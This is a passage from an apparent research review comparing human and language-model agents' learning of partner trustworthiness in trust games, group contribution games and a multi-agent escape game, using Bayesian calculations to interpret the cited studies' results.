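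In a simplified trust game, for example, a player has $1 to keep or share. If the player shares, the partner receives $3 and either returns $1.50 or keeps everything. If the player expects the partner to return the money with probability p, sharing is worth $1.50 × p on average, so it has a higher expected payoff than keeping the $1 when p is above two thirds. With a temperature of 0.45, a player shares 36% of the time when p is 0.50 and 69% of the time when p is 0.90. Researchers choose the values of the learning rate α and the temperature T that make a person's choices most probable. They never observe p directly, so the fitted learning rate depends on the rest of the model being right.

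Wang and Warneken (2026), in *Trusting Wisely?*, tested whether the learning rate falls over time, as it does for a counting learner. Their 96 participants, aged 6 to 11, played 20 rounds with each of two partners, one who shared back 80% of the time and one who shared back 20%. A model with a falling rate fitted best in every age group. For the 10- and 11-year-olds, the rate began at 0.31, close to the counting learner's 1/3. But under the fitted formula, it fell to about 0.01 by the second round, when the counting learner's rate is still 1/4.

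The exact speed of that fall is uncertain, because the estimate was at the edge of the range the researchers allowed. Still, the children's choices also suggest that they stopped learning early. They shared more with the reliable partner, but the gap did not grow over the rounds, and 36 of the 96 couldn't say afterward which partner had shared more. Earlier work by Westhoff and colleagues, which Wang and Warneken summarize, found instead that children aged 8 to 11 kept a high learning rate for all 15 rounds, while adolescents and young adults stopped updating after a few.

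### Separate rates for good and bad news

Many models of trust use one learning rate when a partner behaves better than expected and another when the partner behaves worse. Fareri, Chang and Delgado (2012), in *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry*, fitted such a model to data from 18 adults who played the $1 game above. Participants had already met their three partners in a computerized ball game. One partner always threw them the ball, one never did and one divided the throws equally. In the trust game, all three partners returned money about half the time, regardless of how they had behaved in the ball game.

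The model with two learning rates fitted better than both a model with a fixed expectation of 50% and a model in which people formed a first impression from the ball game and never revised it. This is good evidence that people learned from the trust game itself, but it doesn't show that they needed two learning rates, because Fareri and colleagues did not test a model with a single rate. According to Wang and Warneken, a 2010 study by Chang and colleagues compared a gain-loss model with a simpler kind of belief updating, and the simpler kind fitted adults better.

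The average rates were 0.60 for gains and 0.06 for losses, which describes a very optimistic learner. If a partner returns money with probability q, a learner with rates α₊ and α₋ ends up, on average, expecting

qα₊ / (qα₊ + (1 − q)α₋).

For a partner who returns money half the time, that comes to 0.91. People may not have believed this, since by the end they rated the partner who had always thrown them the ball as less trustworthy than before the trust game. They also played a lottery with the same payoffs, and the fitted rates there were almost identical (0.62 and 0.07), so the optimism was not specific to trust in people. A simpler explanation is that some participants liked to gamble or to be generous. The model assumes that people care only about expected money, so it can explain frequent sharing only by a high expectation, which a learner who mostly ignores losses will have.

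Li, Hao and colleagues (2021) found the reverse in *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*. In their study, 36 adolescents and 36 adults played with two partners. One returned money in 70% of rounds and the other in 30%, until both moved to 50% halfway through the game. A model with separate rates for gains and losses again fitted best, this time against a model with one rate for each half of the game, but the rates for losses were about three times as high as those for gains. The last column of the table applies the formula above to each pair of average rates.

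| Study and partner | Rate after gains | Rate after losses | Long-run expectation if the partner returns money half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fareri and colleagues, all partners | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Li and colleagues, partner who got worse | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Li and colleagues, partner who improved | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

People in such similar games probably don't hold such different beliefs. Part of the difference may come from the choice rule. Both studies capped the temperature at 1, but Li and colleagues counted money in yuan, and a successful investment paid 7.5 instead of 1.5. With larger payoffs, the same cap allows much less randomness. Their average temperature estimate was 0.96, almost at the cap. If people's choices were more random than the model allowed, some of the error may have ended up in the learning-rate estimates.

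A Bayesian learner could not use either pair of rates in every round. It never expects its estimate m to rise or fall on average, so the expected rise, m × α₊(1 − m), must equal the expected fall, (1 − m) × α₋m. This means that α₊ equals α₋. This holds for any prior, provided the learner does not expect the partner to get better or worse between rounds.

Unequal fitted rates do not prove bias, because a Bayesian learner can produce them too. A fitted rate is an average over a whole game, but a Bayesian learner's rate changes during the game. If most of a partner's failures come early, when the learner knows little, its fitted rate will be higher for losses than for gains. A safer test is to simulate a Bayesian learner on the same sequence of events, fit the same model to its behavior, and compare the resulting rates with the person's.

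### Does bad conduct count for more?

Many psychologists think that bad behavior changes trust more than good behavior does. Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create, and Roy Baumeister and colleagues defended a general version of the idea in *Bad Is Stronger than Good* (2001). The usual explanation is that bad acts are more informative. Bad people often behave well, if only because most situations give them no reason not to, but good people rarely do serious harm. A Bayesian learner with these assumptions would also trust a partner much less after one bad act.

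An experimenter testing whether people are biased has to make good and bad acts equally informative. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, did this with two fictional people who repeatedly chose whether to give a stranger painful electric shocks for money. The worse one would do it for £0.43 a shock, while the better one wanted £2.40. Participants predicted each choice, saw the answer, and regularly rated the person's character and, in most of the studies, how sure they were. The researchers matched the two sequences of choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well about both people.

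People's beliefs about the worse person were less certain and changed more from one choice to the next. On a logarithmic scale of volatility, the gap between the two people was 0.43 for participants and 0.015 for the ideal observer. A difference of 0.5 on this scale corresponds to about 20% in the variance of a belief. The effect was absent when another group judged basketball players of high and low skill, so it seems to concern morality rather than poor performance in general. Todorov (2018) comments in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive* that people are quick to think badly of someone but leave themselves room to correct the judgment.

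The last of the six studies is consistent with the older claim that bad conduct has more effect than good conduct. The person's behavior changed partway through, and character ratings moved by an average of 22.1 points when it got worse and 11.5 when it improved. But ratings also moved more for people who had started out bad (19.0 points) than for those who had started out good (14.9), and this difference was clearest when behavior improved. Bad conduct can therefore have more effect on opinions even when bad opinions are easier to change.

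Siegel and colleagues suggest that signs of bad character are threatening, and that the threat makes people less certain and more attentive. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* restates the result in Bayesian terms: people update as if bad people were more changeable. Someone who believed this would be right to learn faster about bad people. On this account, people would depart from the ideal observer by making an assumption about bad people that nothing in the experiment supported, rather than by misusing the evidence.

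The participants watched someone mildly harm a stranger and lost nothing themselves. In the trust game, where a bad partner costs the player money, people's ratings suggest that bad news counts for more than good news, but their choices suggest the opposite. When the good partner in Li and colleagues' study got worse, its trustworthiness rating fell from 5.8 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, while the improving partner's rating rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. Yet people kept sharing with the good partner about as often as before and shared with the improving one about 15 percentage points more often. The researchers think that people noticed the decline but were lenient because continued cooperation could still pay.

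### Mistakes, lies and forgiveness

How far trust recovers depends on what people think went wrong. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) distinguished failures of competence from failures of integrity. A teammate who misreads a spreadsheet has failed in competence, while one who invents a figure to save time has failed in integrity. One misread figure is weak evidence against a teammate with a good record, because competent people make occasional mistakes. Honest people hardly ever invent figures, so a single invented figure is strong evidence of dishonesty, even if the resulting error is the same size. It also makes the teammate's earlier correct figures less reassuring, because a dishonest person may have had no reason to cheat at the time.

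Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the effects of untrustworthy behavior and deception in a laboratory experiment. After untrustworthy behavior alone, a consistent run of trustworthy actions restored trust effectively. When the same behavior came with deception, trust never fully recovered, even if the partner apologized, promised to do better and then behaved well. A learner who only counts good and bad actions would treat the two cases the same. A Bayesian who considers the partner's motives could tell them apart, because someone who lied to gain trust may also behave well for a while to regain it. We can't say whether participants forgave too little without knowing what they believed about liars.

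Whether people regain trust in a partner also depends on whether they believe people can change. In *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, participants who thought that moral character can change were more likely to trust again after an apology and good behavior than those who thought it fixed. A short message was enough to induce either view. Like a forgetting factor below 1 or a chance that the partner switches states, belief in change makes old offenses less relevant to predicting what the partner will do next. Two people who both follow Bayes' rule can therefore see the same betrayal and apology and disagree about whether to forgive.

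A partner's betrayal may be unintentional. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an intended move could be switched to its opposite by chance. Players used many different strategies. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing the partner. FORRT's online atlas of replications records one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

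Bayes' rule can explain why leniency makes sense. Suppose one move in eight misfires, and a player thinks the partner is equally likely to be someone who always means to cooperate or someone who always means to defect. Each cooperative move makes the odds of a cooperator seven times higher, and each defection makes them seven times lower. After three cooperative moves and one defection, the player should still be 98% sure that the partner means to cooperate. After a second defection the figure is 88%, and after a third it is 50%. But if the partner defects in the first round, the player should be only 12.5% sure, so the same reasoning does not support forgiving every first defection. Lenient play also does not prove that people reason this way, because a player may be certain that a defection was deliberate and still find it profitable to let it pass.

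### Learning how changeable a partner is

A model with a fixed learning rate treats the learner as already knowing how quickly partners change. In hierarchical Bayesian models, the learner infers this from the partner's conduct. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, studied 16 pairs of men. In each of 192 rounds, one man bet on blue or green after seeing a pie chart of the true odds. The other man, his adviser, held up a card to recommend a color. The adviser had better information, which was right 80% of the time. He earned a bonus if the bettor's final score fell within certain ranges, so at some points he gained by helping and at others by misleading.

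The best-fitting model has three levels. The lowest represents whether a given piece of advice is correct, the middle represents the adviser's current tendency to give correct advice, and the highest represents the volatility of that tendency, or how quickly it changes. A prediction error at one level changes the belief at the level above. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes the size of this change as the prediction error multiplied by the uncertainty of the prior belief. When the adviser seems to be changing, old evidence is less useful for predicting what he will do now, so the player becomes more uncertain and learns faster. The player's learning slows again during stable periods.

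To set the right learning rate, the learner has to tell volatility from ordinary noise. An adviser whose honesty stays at 60% produces many surprises, and so does one who switches from mostly honest to mostly misleading. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* draws this distinction. The learning rate should be low for a noisy but stable adviser, because each surprise means little, and high for a changeable one, because a surprise may be the first sign of a new policy.

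The three-level model explained the players' choices better than a Rescorla-Wagner model or a Bayesian model without the volatility level. The probability that models of its kind were the most common among such players was 0.99. Players also seemed to use volatility when choosing, since they followed their beliefs more consistently when they thought the adviser's intentions were stable. But Diaconescu and colleagues had told them, truthfully, that those intentions might change during the game, so the experiment shows that people can track changeability when warned about it, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

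### Two different standards

"Human-like" and "Bayesian" are therefore different standards, though the same behavior can meet both. The players who sped up their learning when an adviser became unpredictable came close to Bayesian updating. In other tasks people depart from it. Duncan and colleagues note that they may give too much weight to what they already believed (conservatism) or to the latest evidence (base-rate neglect).

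A language model agent could follow Bayes' rule without resembling people, or resemble people without following Bayes' rule. If the prompt correctly describes a partner's reliability as fixed, an agent that behaves like a counting learner would hardly react to a failure after a long run of successes, as Bayes' rule requires, but a person with a steady learning rate of 0.2 would react strongly. An agent with the average learning rates from Fareri and colleagues' study would resemble the 18 adults in that study, but it would estimate the reliability of a partner who fails half the time at about 91%.

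The human standard is also less settled than the Bayesian one. Some studies estimate that people learn more from gains than from losses, while others estimate the reverse, and the estimates change with age and with how researchers model choice. To claim that an agent updates as people do, an experimenter needs data from people who played the same game against the same sequence of partner behavior, and must fit the same model to both the people and the agent.

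## Do agents tell reliable partners from unreliable ones?

Hang, Ling and Liu (2026) had 100 people and three language models (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) play a 50-round trust game. People adjusted their trust to the partner's trustworthiness, and they reacted about equally to unexpected gains and unexpected violations. Each model played in its own typical way, which hardly changed with the partner's conduct. Hang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked any mechanism for social learning.

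That conclusion depends on what the prompts contained. If the prompt for round 30 listed the 29 earlier rounds, the models ignored a great deal of evidence. If it described only the current round, they had nothing to learn from, and an ideal Bayesian would have done no better. The study's abstract doesn't include this detail.

A 2025 preprint, *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, has the same ambiguity. The only model it tested was ChatGPT-3.5, which played 50 rounds with partners of high or low trustworthiness, labeled either human or AI. ChatGPT-3.5 favored the partners labeled human and did not distinguish trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. People did distinguish them, and adapted even when they met a different partner in every round, so they must have been learning about partners in general as well as about individuals.

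### When the prompt contains the record

GPT-3.5 did adjust to its partner's repayments in a study that gave it a full record of play. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a ten-round trust game in which the agent received 20 units per round and the experimenter tripled whatever it invested. The prompt listed the amount invested in every earlier round, the amounts the partner kept and repaid, and the agent's earnings. The partner was a program that returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the money at random. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each played 200 games, and all four tended to invest more after a high repayment than after a low one. DeepSeek-V3 responded least and Gemini-1.5 most, while GPT-3.5 responded moderately, much as people do. The unresponsive play in the preprint is therefore less likely to have come from a basic inability to use a partner's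 history.

A strong response to the last repayment isn't necessarily good learning, though. This partner's repayments were independent of each other, so each was one more piece of evidence about its average. A counting learner would react less to each new repayment as the record grew, so Gemini-1.5 may have been overreacting. The average repayment was 50%, well above the one third at which investing breaks even, so the most profitable policy was to invest all 20 units every time. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested too little, rarely more than 10 units even after the partner had returned nearly everything. Investing 10 units instead of 20 earns an average of 5 fewer units per round with this partner.

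Zhang and colleagues then trained two kinds of partner to influence each model. The selfish kind tried to maximize its own earnings, and the fair kind tried to equalize both players' earnings. GPT-3.5 kept investing heavily while the selfish partner repaid little, and that partner ended with 377 units, compared with 273 against people. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 avoided such losses because they trusted neither partner much. They steadily reduced their investments with the fair partner too, even when it made moderate repayments. Gemini-1.5 came closest to telling the two apart. It invested more when the fair partner repaid well early on, and it finished slightly ahead of the selfish one, 224 units to 205.

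Some of this rigidity has nothing to do with partners. The same models also played a game with no partner, choosing 100 times between two planets that each yielded gold 25% of the time. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 settled on one planet soon after it first yielded gold and seldom left it, while people often switched after failures. A learner that counted successes and failures from a uniform prior would have switched eventually, because its estimated chance of gold would fall toward 0.25 for the familiar planet but stay at 0.50 for an untried one.

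### An agent that sends nothing learns nothing

Reluctance to explore does more harm in the trust game, where an agent can learn how much a partner returns only by sending money. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds with a program that returned a fixed share (none, half or all) of the tripled money. They started a new conversation each round, but told the model that the partner was the same and gave the average amounts it had sent and received so far. Because the share was fixed, those two averages were enough to work it out. For example, an agent that has sent an average of $4 and got back an average of $6 can tell that the partner returns half, since the $4 is tripled to $12.

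The researchers also changed one word at the start of the prompt, which described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. They scored each model by its earnings as a fraction of the most it could have earned, so the average amount it sent can be calculated from its score. For example, an agent that starts each round with $10 and sends S dollars in total ends with 100 − S dollars if the partner returns nothing and 100 + S/2 dollars if the partner returns half. The table shows the average dollars sent per round, first to the partner that returned nothing and then to the one that returned half. These amounts may be off by up to about $0.15 because the published scores are rounded.

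| Model | Helpful | Profit-maximizing | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6 / 4.9 | 2.6 / 4.9 | 5.3 / 6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 / 5.5 | 0.6 / 4.9 | 4.0 / 8.5 |
| o1-mini | 0.4 / 6.7 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 8.7 / 9.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.8 / 9.4 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8 / 9.1 | 0.7 / 7.0 | 4.3 / 9.7 |

When acting as a helpful assistant, o3-mini distinguished reliable from unreliable partners almost perfectly. It sent almost nothing to either when acting as a profit-maximizing assistant, and when acting as a risk-seeking one, it sent the full $10 in every round to a partner that never returned any money.

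Only the risk-seeking agent had evidence to ignore, although the last two results both look like the same failure to adapt. That agent's prompt said it had been sending $10 and getting nothing back, and sending money to such a partner is a near-certain loss rather than a risk. The profit-maximizing agent had almost no evidence about its partner because it had hardly sent anything.

It could have obtained that evidence by sending $1 in the first round. If the partner returns nothing, the agent loses $1. If the partner returns half, the agent gains 50 cents and can then make $5 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of $45.50. The test is worth making if the agent puts the chance that the partner will return half above about 2%. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 proposed starting with a small amount and sending more if the partner returned some. o1-mini instead treated the first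 round as a game played only once, in which a selfish partner would keep everything.

In later rounds, o1-mini also misread its record. After sending nothing and receiving nothing, it concluded that "transferring funds does not yield any additional benefit". But every partner returns nothing when it receives nothing, so this record is equally likely with an honest partner or a cheat. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the agent's belief unchanged.

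Li and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's better results to forward planning and an ability to reason about the other player. The "helpful" column suggests a narrower explanation, that OpenAI's models could use a partner's record but "profit-maximizing" led them to a textbook argument that ruled out collecting one.

### Newer models in a group game

The models in these experiments are now well out of date. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested five newer ones in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. The prompt lists every player's past contributions.

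In one part of the study, a single agent played with five scripted partners. When the partners always contributed 0, the agent could not reach the target even by contributing all 40 of its units. When they always contributed 4, they reached the target without its help. In both cases, the agent earned most by contributing nothing. The researchers did not tell the agent that its partners followed scripts, so it had reason to contribute until it had seen how they behaved. That reason no longer applied once the pool had reached the target or could not reach it anymore. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed per game before and after that point.

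| Model | Before, partners give 0 | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give 0 | After, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |

These agents responded to their partners. In games with partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in the agents' contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. However, an agent can respond to its partners without learning how reliable they are, and the models responded in quite different ways.

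GPT-5.6 Luna shows the clearest sign of learning. With generous partners, it contributed only 4.5 units, about two rounds' worth at the usual rate, although the pool took five or six rounds to fill. It seems to have relied on the others to keep contributing. It also contributed only 10.5 units when its five partners were Grok 4.20 agents, which tend to contribute far more than their share.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also stopped contributing, but only once the target was mathematically out of reach. Suppose five partners have given nothing for three rounds while the agent has given 2 units each time. To reach the target, each partner would have to give almost 3 units a round for the rest of the game. A learner that started with a uniform prior and counted the partners' 15 refusals together would estimate a 1 in 17 chance that a given partner contributes next round. An agent can work out when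 the target is out of reach by adding up the contributions, without any belief about its partners.

Qwen3-235B gave about 30 units alongside partners who gave nothing and about 20 alongside partners who gave the maximum. Partner type had a large effect on its contributions, but it adjusted them in a direction that lost money. Grok 4.20 contributed about 16 units to a pool that had already reached its target. Arithmetic errors may partly explain this, because the prompt did not show the running total.

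The agents also may not have been trying to maximize their own earnings. The prompt never stated a player's goal, and it said the group "must" reach the target. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution in games with no risk of catastrophe fell from 18 units to 0.3. They tested this only in games where all six players were the same model, so the effect of these changes on play with scripted partners is unknown. With the original prompt, the agents played optimally in 186 of 1,000 scripted games. In all 186, the best policy was the equal split that most of the agents favored anyway.

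When different models played together, agents could not have detected one kind of unreliability from the record they had. Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. After nine contributions in a row, a counting learner would expect a tenth with probability 10/11. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. To anticipate that Qwen would stop giving, the agents would have needed a record of earlier games, but their prompts covered only the current one.

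The evidence that models ignore a partner's conduct altogether therefore comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and most of the 2026 models do not ignore it. Strong defaults still appear among the 2026 models, and several models depart from theirs too late or in the wrong direction. The models that kept paying after the outcome was settled were a version of Qwen3-235B without a thinking mode and the non-reasoning variant of Grok 4.20. The researchers chose all five models as the sort that companies might run in large numbers, so the results provide little evidence about stronger models.

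Games may also understate what agents can learn. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* points out that trust games reduce trust to a few numerical choices within a fixed payoff structure. Outside these games, agents in Chen's study reduced their checking of a reliable teammate by 60 to 85%. But *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* also describes security research in which agents treated whatever other agents wrote as equally credible unless prompted to be skeptical.

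### What agents expect before they have evidence

A default may reflect what a model already believes about partners. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to measure those beliefs in 20 models with a method called iterated in-context learning. The model reads how much money five people received in a trust game and how much they returned, then predicts what fraction another person will return. The researchers simulate five new people who return that fraction on average, show the model the results, and ask again. They repeat this 30 times. Because each batch is small, every prediction shifts slightly toward the model's own expectations, and eventually the starting data no longer affect the predictions.

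Suppose a Bayesian learner's prior matches the behavior of real people, who return 37% on average with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The five transactions total $75, and Yan and colleagues treat each dollar as a separate success or failure, so the prior carries as much weight as about 17 dollars of evidence. If the first batch shows returns of 90%, the learner predicts about 80%, then 72% after the next batch, and about 38% by the twentieth. A learner with a uniform prior would lower its prediction much more slowly, to about 74% by the twentieth batch.

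The 20 models typically settled within 20 iterations. This suggests that they gave their expectations far more weight than a uniform prior would, or that they partly disregarded the data. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes the model updates by Bayes' rule. The method may also make priors look narrower than they are. If the model reports its average estimate each time, as the researchers assume, the predictions center on the right value but vary too little. For the learner in this example, the standard deviation of the predictions would be about 8 points instead of 11.

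GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human figures. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that people would return less than they do, while the predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if there were two kinds of people. Small differences can matter because people return 37% on average, just above the one third at which sending money breaks even. But the models were prompted to imagine being a behavioral economist and predict what people would do in an experiment. A model could do well by reproducing published results, and its predictions might be quite different for an AI partner in its own game.

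Descriptions of the players also changed the predictions. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of the person sending the money, including "a doctor", "an AI" and several public figures, and the predicted return to that person ranged from 30 to 45%. In another test, GPT-4.1 predicted a return of 18% to a sender who was neither warm nor competent, 20% to one who was only competent, 35% to one who was only warm, and 45% to one who was both. These are predictions of how well people will treat a sender, so they don't show how much GPT-4.1 would rely on a warm or competent partner. *Do you feel ‘judged’ by AI?* (Steigman, 2026) describes research that comes closer to that question. Models that judged people favored competence and integrity, as humans do, but applied these standards more rigidly and could show more consistent demographic biases.

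Researchers can also give the agent itself a character. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small open models play 20 characters, such as a trusting student and a cynic, in a 15-round game with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Characters built around kindness or duty cooperated most consistently, and analytical ones were more likely to exploit the partner. The choice of model also mattered. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3:3b, cooperated in every round of most sessions. Their partner, a character run by GPT-4.1 mini, rarely exploited them, so they may have cooperated because they judged it reliable, or without judging it at all.

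### Labels that outlast the evidence

ChatGPT-3.5 kept preferring partners labeled human, whatever those partners did. It may have had a strong prior about humans and AI systems, or it may not have been learning. Bayes' rule allows any prior, including one that 50 rounds barely change, so the persistent preference alone doesn't show an error.

Suppose an agent initially expects partners labeled human to return money 70% of the time and partners labeled AI 40% of the time, and gives each prior the weight of n observed rounds. Whatever their label, some partners return money in 80% of rounds and others in 20%. After 50 rounds, the agent's expectations for two partners who behave the same but have different labels still differ by 0.3n/(n + 50). Its expectations for a reliable and an unreliable partner with the same label differ by 30/(n + 50).

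| Weight of the prior, in rounds | Difference due to label | Difference due to conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

An agent whose prior was as strong as 100 rounds of evidence would keep much of the label effect, but it would also clearly distinguish good partners from bad ones. The prior would have to be as strong as 1,000 rounds for conduct to matter only a tenth as much as the label, and that is a lot of confidence to draw from one word about a stranger. If ChatGPT-3.5 did have the full record in its prompt, a failure to learn is the more plausible explanation.

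People may have this problem too. *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who is more trustworthy, AI or people?") reports a repeated trust game in which people's investments in human partners fell more steeply when those partners returned money less often. When partners were labeled AI, how often they returned money had no significant effect on how investments changed over time. The model trusted human partners regardless of how they behaved, and the people in this study came closer to doing that with AI partners.

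Labels can also affect choices for reasons unrelated to expected reliability. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing a 20-round game with either "another AI agent" or a copy of themselves, in which each player could contribute up to 10 points per round to a common pool. The label changed average contributions by as much as 4 points. When the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked for reasoning before each choice, the largest difference fell to 1.3 points and most were below half a point. If the label effect reflected a firm belief about copies of oneself, it should not depend so much on how the rules are worded and repeated.

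An experimenter could tell a strong prior from a failure to learn by lengthening the record. An agent whose prior counts as much as 1,000 rounds of evidence shows a difference of only 0.03 between good and bad partners after 50 rounds, but 0.20 after 500. An agent that isn't learning shows no difference at either point. The prompt can state that a partner returned money in 400 of 500 earlier rounds, so the experimenter doesn't have to play them. If the agent responds to that sentence but not to a transcript with the same totals, the problem is in how it extracts the evidence rather than in its prior.

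The experimenter could also tell the agent that partners with either label are equally likely to be reliable. A Bayesian agent that believed this would use the same prior for both labels, so the label should no longer affect its stated probabilities. If the agent then states the same probability for both labels but still sends more money to partners labeled human, the label is affecting its generosity or some other motive, and more evidence about reliability should not remove the difference.

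## What happens to an agent's trust after a partner fails?

Chen built an escape game for *Trust Between AI Agents* in which trusting a teammate saves money, but trusting a wrong answer can be fatal. Four players need a four-part password to get out. Each has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. Players know the question and answer only for their own puzzle. For the other three, they see who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

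In each round, a player can pass, check a teammate's puzzle or volunteer to submit the password. Checking costs one of the player's four coins and lets the player solve the puzzle itself. If the player's answer matches the teammate's, the player joins the list of endorsers. Otherwise, it appears as a rival answer. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one surviving player dies at random. Players who escape score the coins they have left, and the others score nothing.

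Three of the players run on the model being tested. The fourth, D, follows a script that sets which games it gets wrong. One version of D is always right. The others fail in game 1, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5, and are right in the rest of the 11 games. Agents keep a running summary from game to game, except in the memoryless baseline. The samples are small, with 10 runs for each failure schedule and five for the reliable D. The six models Chen tested all have newer successors.

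### Trust as checking less

Chen measures trust by how much less an agent checks than it would without memory, an idea with a basis in game theory. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), by Perret, Han and colleagues, defines trust as reduced monitoring, which an observer can measure without knowing what an agent is thinking and without confusing trust with cooperation. An agent using one of the paper's strategies monitors its partner every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin. After that the agent checks only occasionally, but if it catches a defection, it monitors every round again for the rest of the game. An earlier version of the model, in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), showed that such strategies can do better than tit-for-tat when monitoring greatly reduces an agent's payoff.

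When D was reliable, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.86 checks per game without memory and 1.33 with it, and GPT-5.1 averaged 2.80 and 0.42. These counts must cover the three agents together, since each has only four coins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked much less with memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and the reduction for GPT-5.4 mini was too small to distinguish from zero.

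The drop includes checks on all three teammates, so it doesn't measure trust in D alone. With a reliable D, Opus aimed only 12% of its checks at D's puzzle, or about 0.16 per game. If the memoryless Opus agents divided their checks evenly among their teammates, about 1.6 per game went to D. In that case, checks on D fell by about 1.5 per game, out of a total drop of 3.5. The rest of the drop came from fewer checks on the other two teammates, who ran on the same model. Opus may have learned to trust them too, or it may have learned something about the game, such as that hesitating gets players killed.

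Habit is another possible explanation. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared agents with people on psychological tasks and found that memory made agents more likely than people to repeat their previous decisions. An agent whose summary records that it skipped a check last time might skip it again just because of that record. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could let agents play several games with a reliable D and then replace D with a stranger. An agent that had learned to trust D in particular should start checking the fourth puzzle again. If it doesn't, habit or experience with the game is a better explanation.

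### Where suspicion lands

When D failed, the four models that had cut back on checking began to check more again. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.87 checks per game across the failure schedules, between its averages with a reliable D and with no memory. According to Chen, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their new checks on D's puzzle, while the two Claude models became more cautious toward the whole team.

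Rechecking everyone may look like a failure to identify the culprit, but it can be a reasonable response to the evidence. The agents' only clues that D was wrong are a failed password or two rival answers to the same puzzle. Suppose an agent thinks each of its three teammates has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and then a volunteer dies. The agent knows that its own part of the password was right, so at least one of the other three was wrong. The probability that any particular teammate was wrong rises to

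0.1 / (1 − 0.9³) = 0.37.

This applies equally to D and to the two teammates who made no mistake, so a Bayesian learner should be more suspicious of all three. However, the puzzles involve only one- and two-digit numbers, so an agent that has checked D's puzzle itself and got a different answer can be fairly sure who was wrong, while a third agent that sees only the two answers can't. Whether an agent should single out D therefore depends on how it learned of the error, and a comparison of models would need to account for that.

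Chen's detailed figures for the two Claude models also complicate the idea that both of them recheck everyone. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share aimed at D. An agent that spread its checks evenly over its teammates' puzzles would aim a third of them at D. The averages leave out the games in which D was wrong. The second column gives a counting learner's average expectation that D will fail, over the same games, if it starts with a uniform prior and sees every outcome. (For the reliable D, it assumes 11 games.)

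| Games in which D fails | Counting learner's expected chance of failure | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 1.33 | 0.123 | 2.20 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 2.11 | 0.246 | 2.19 | 0.247 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 0.274 | 2.87 | 0.388 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.39 | 2.27 | 0.368 | 2.11 | 0.237 |
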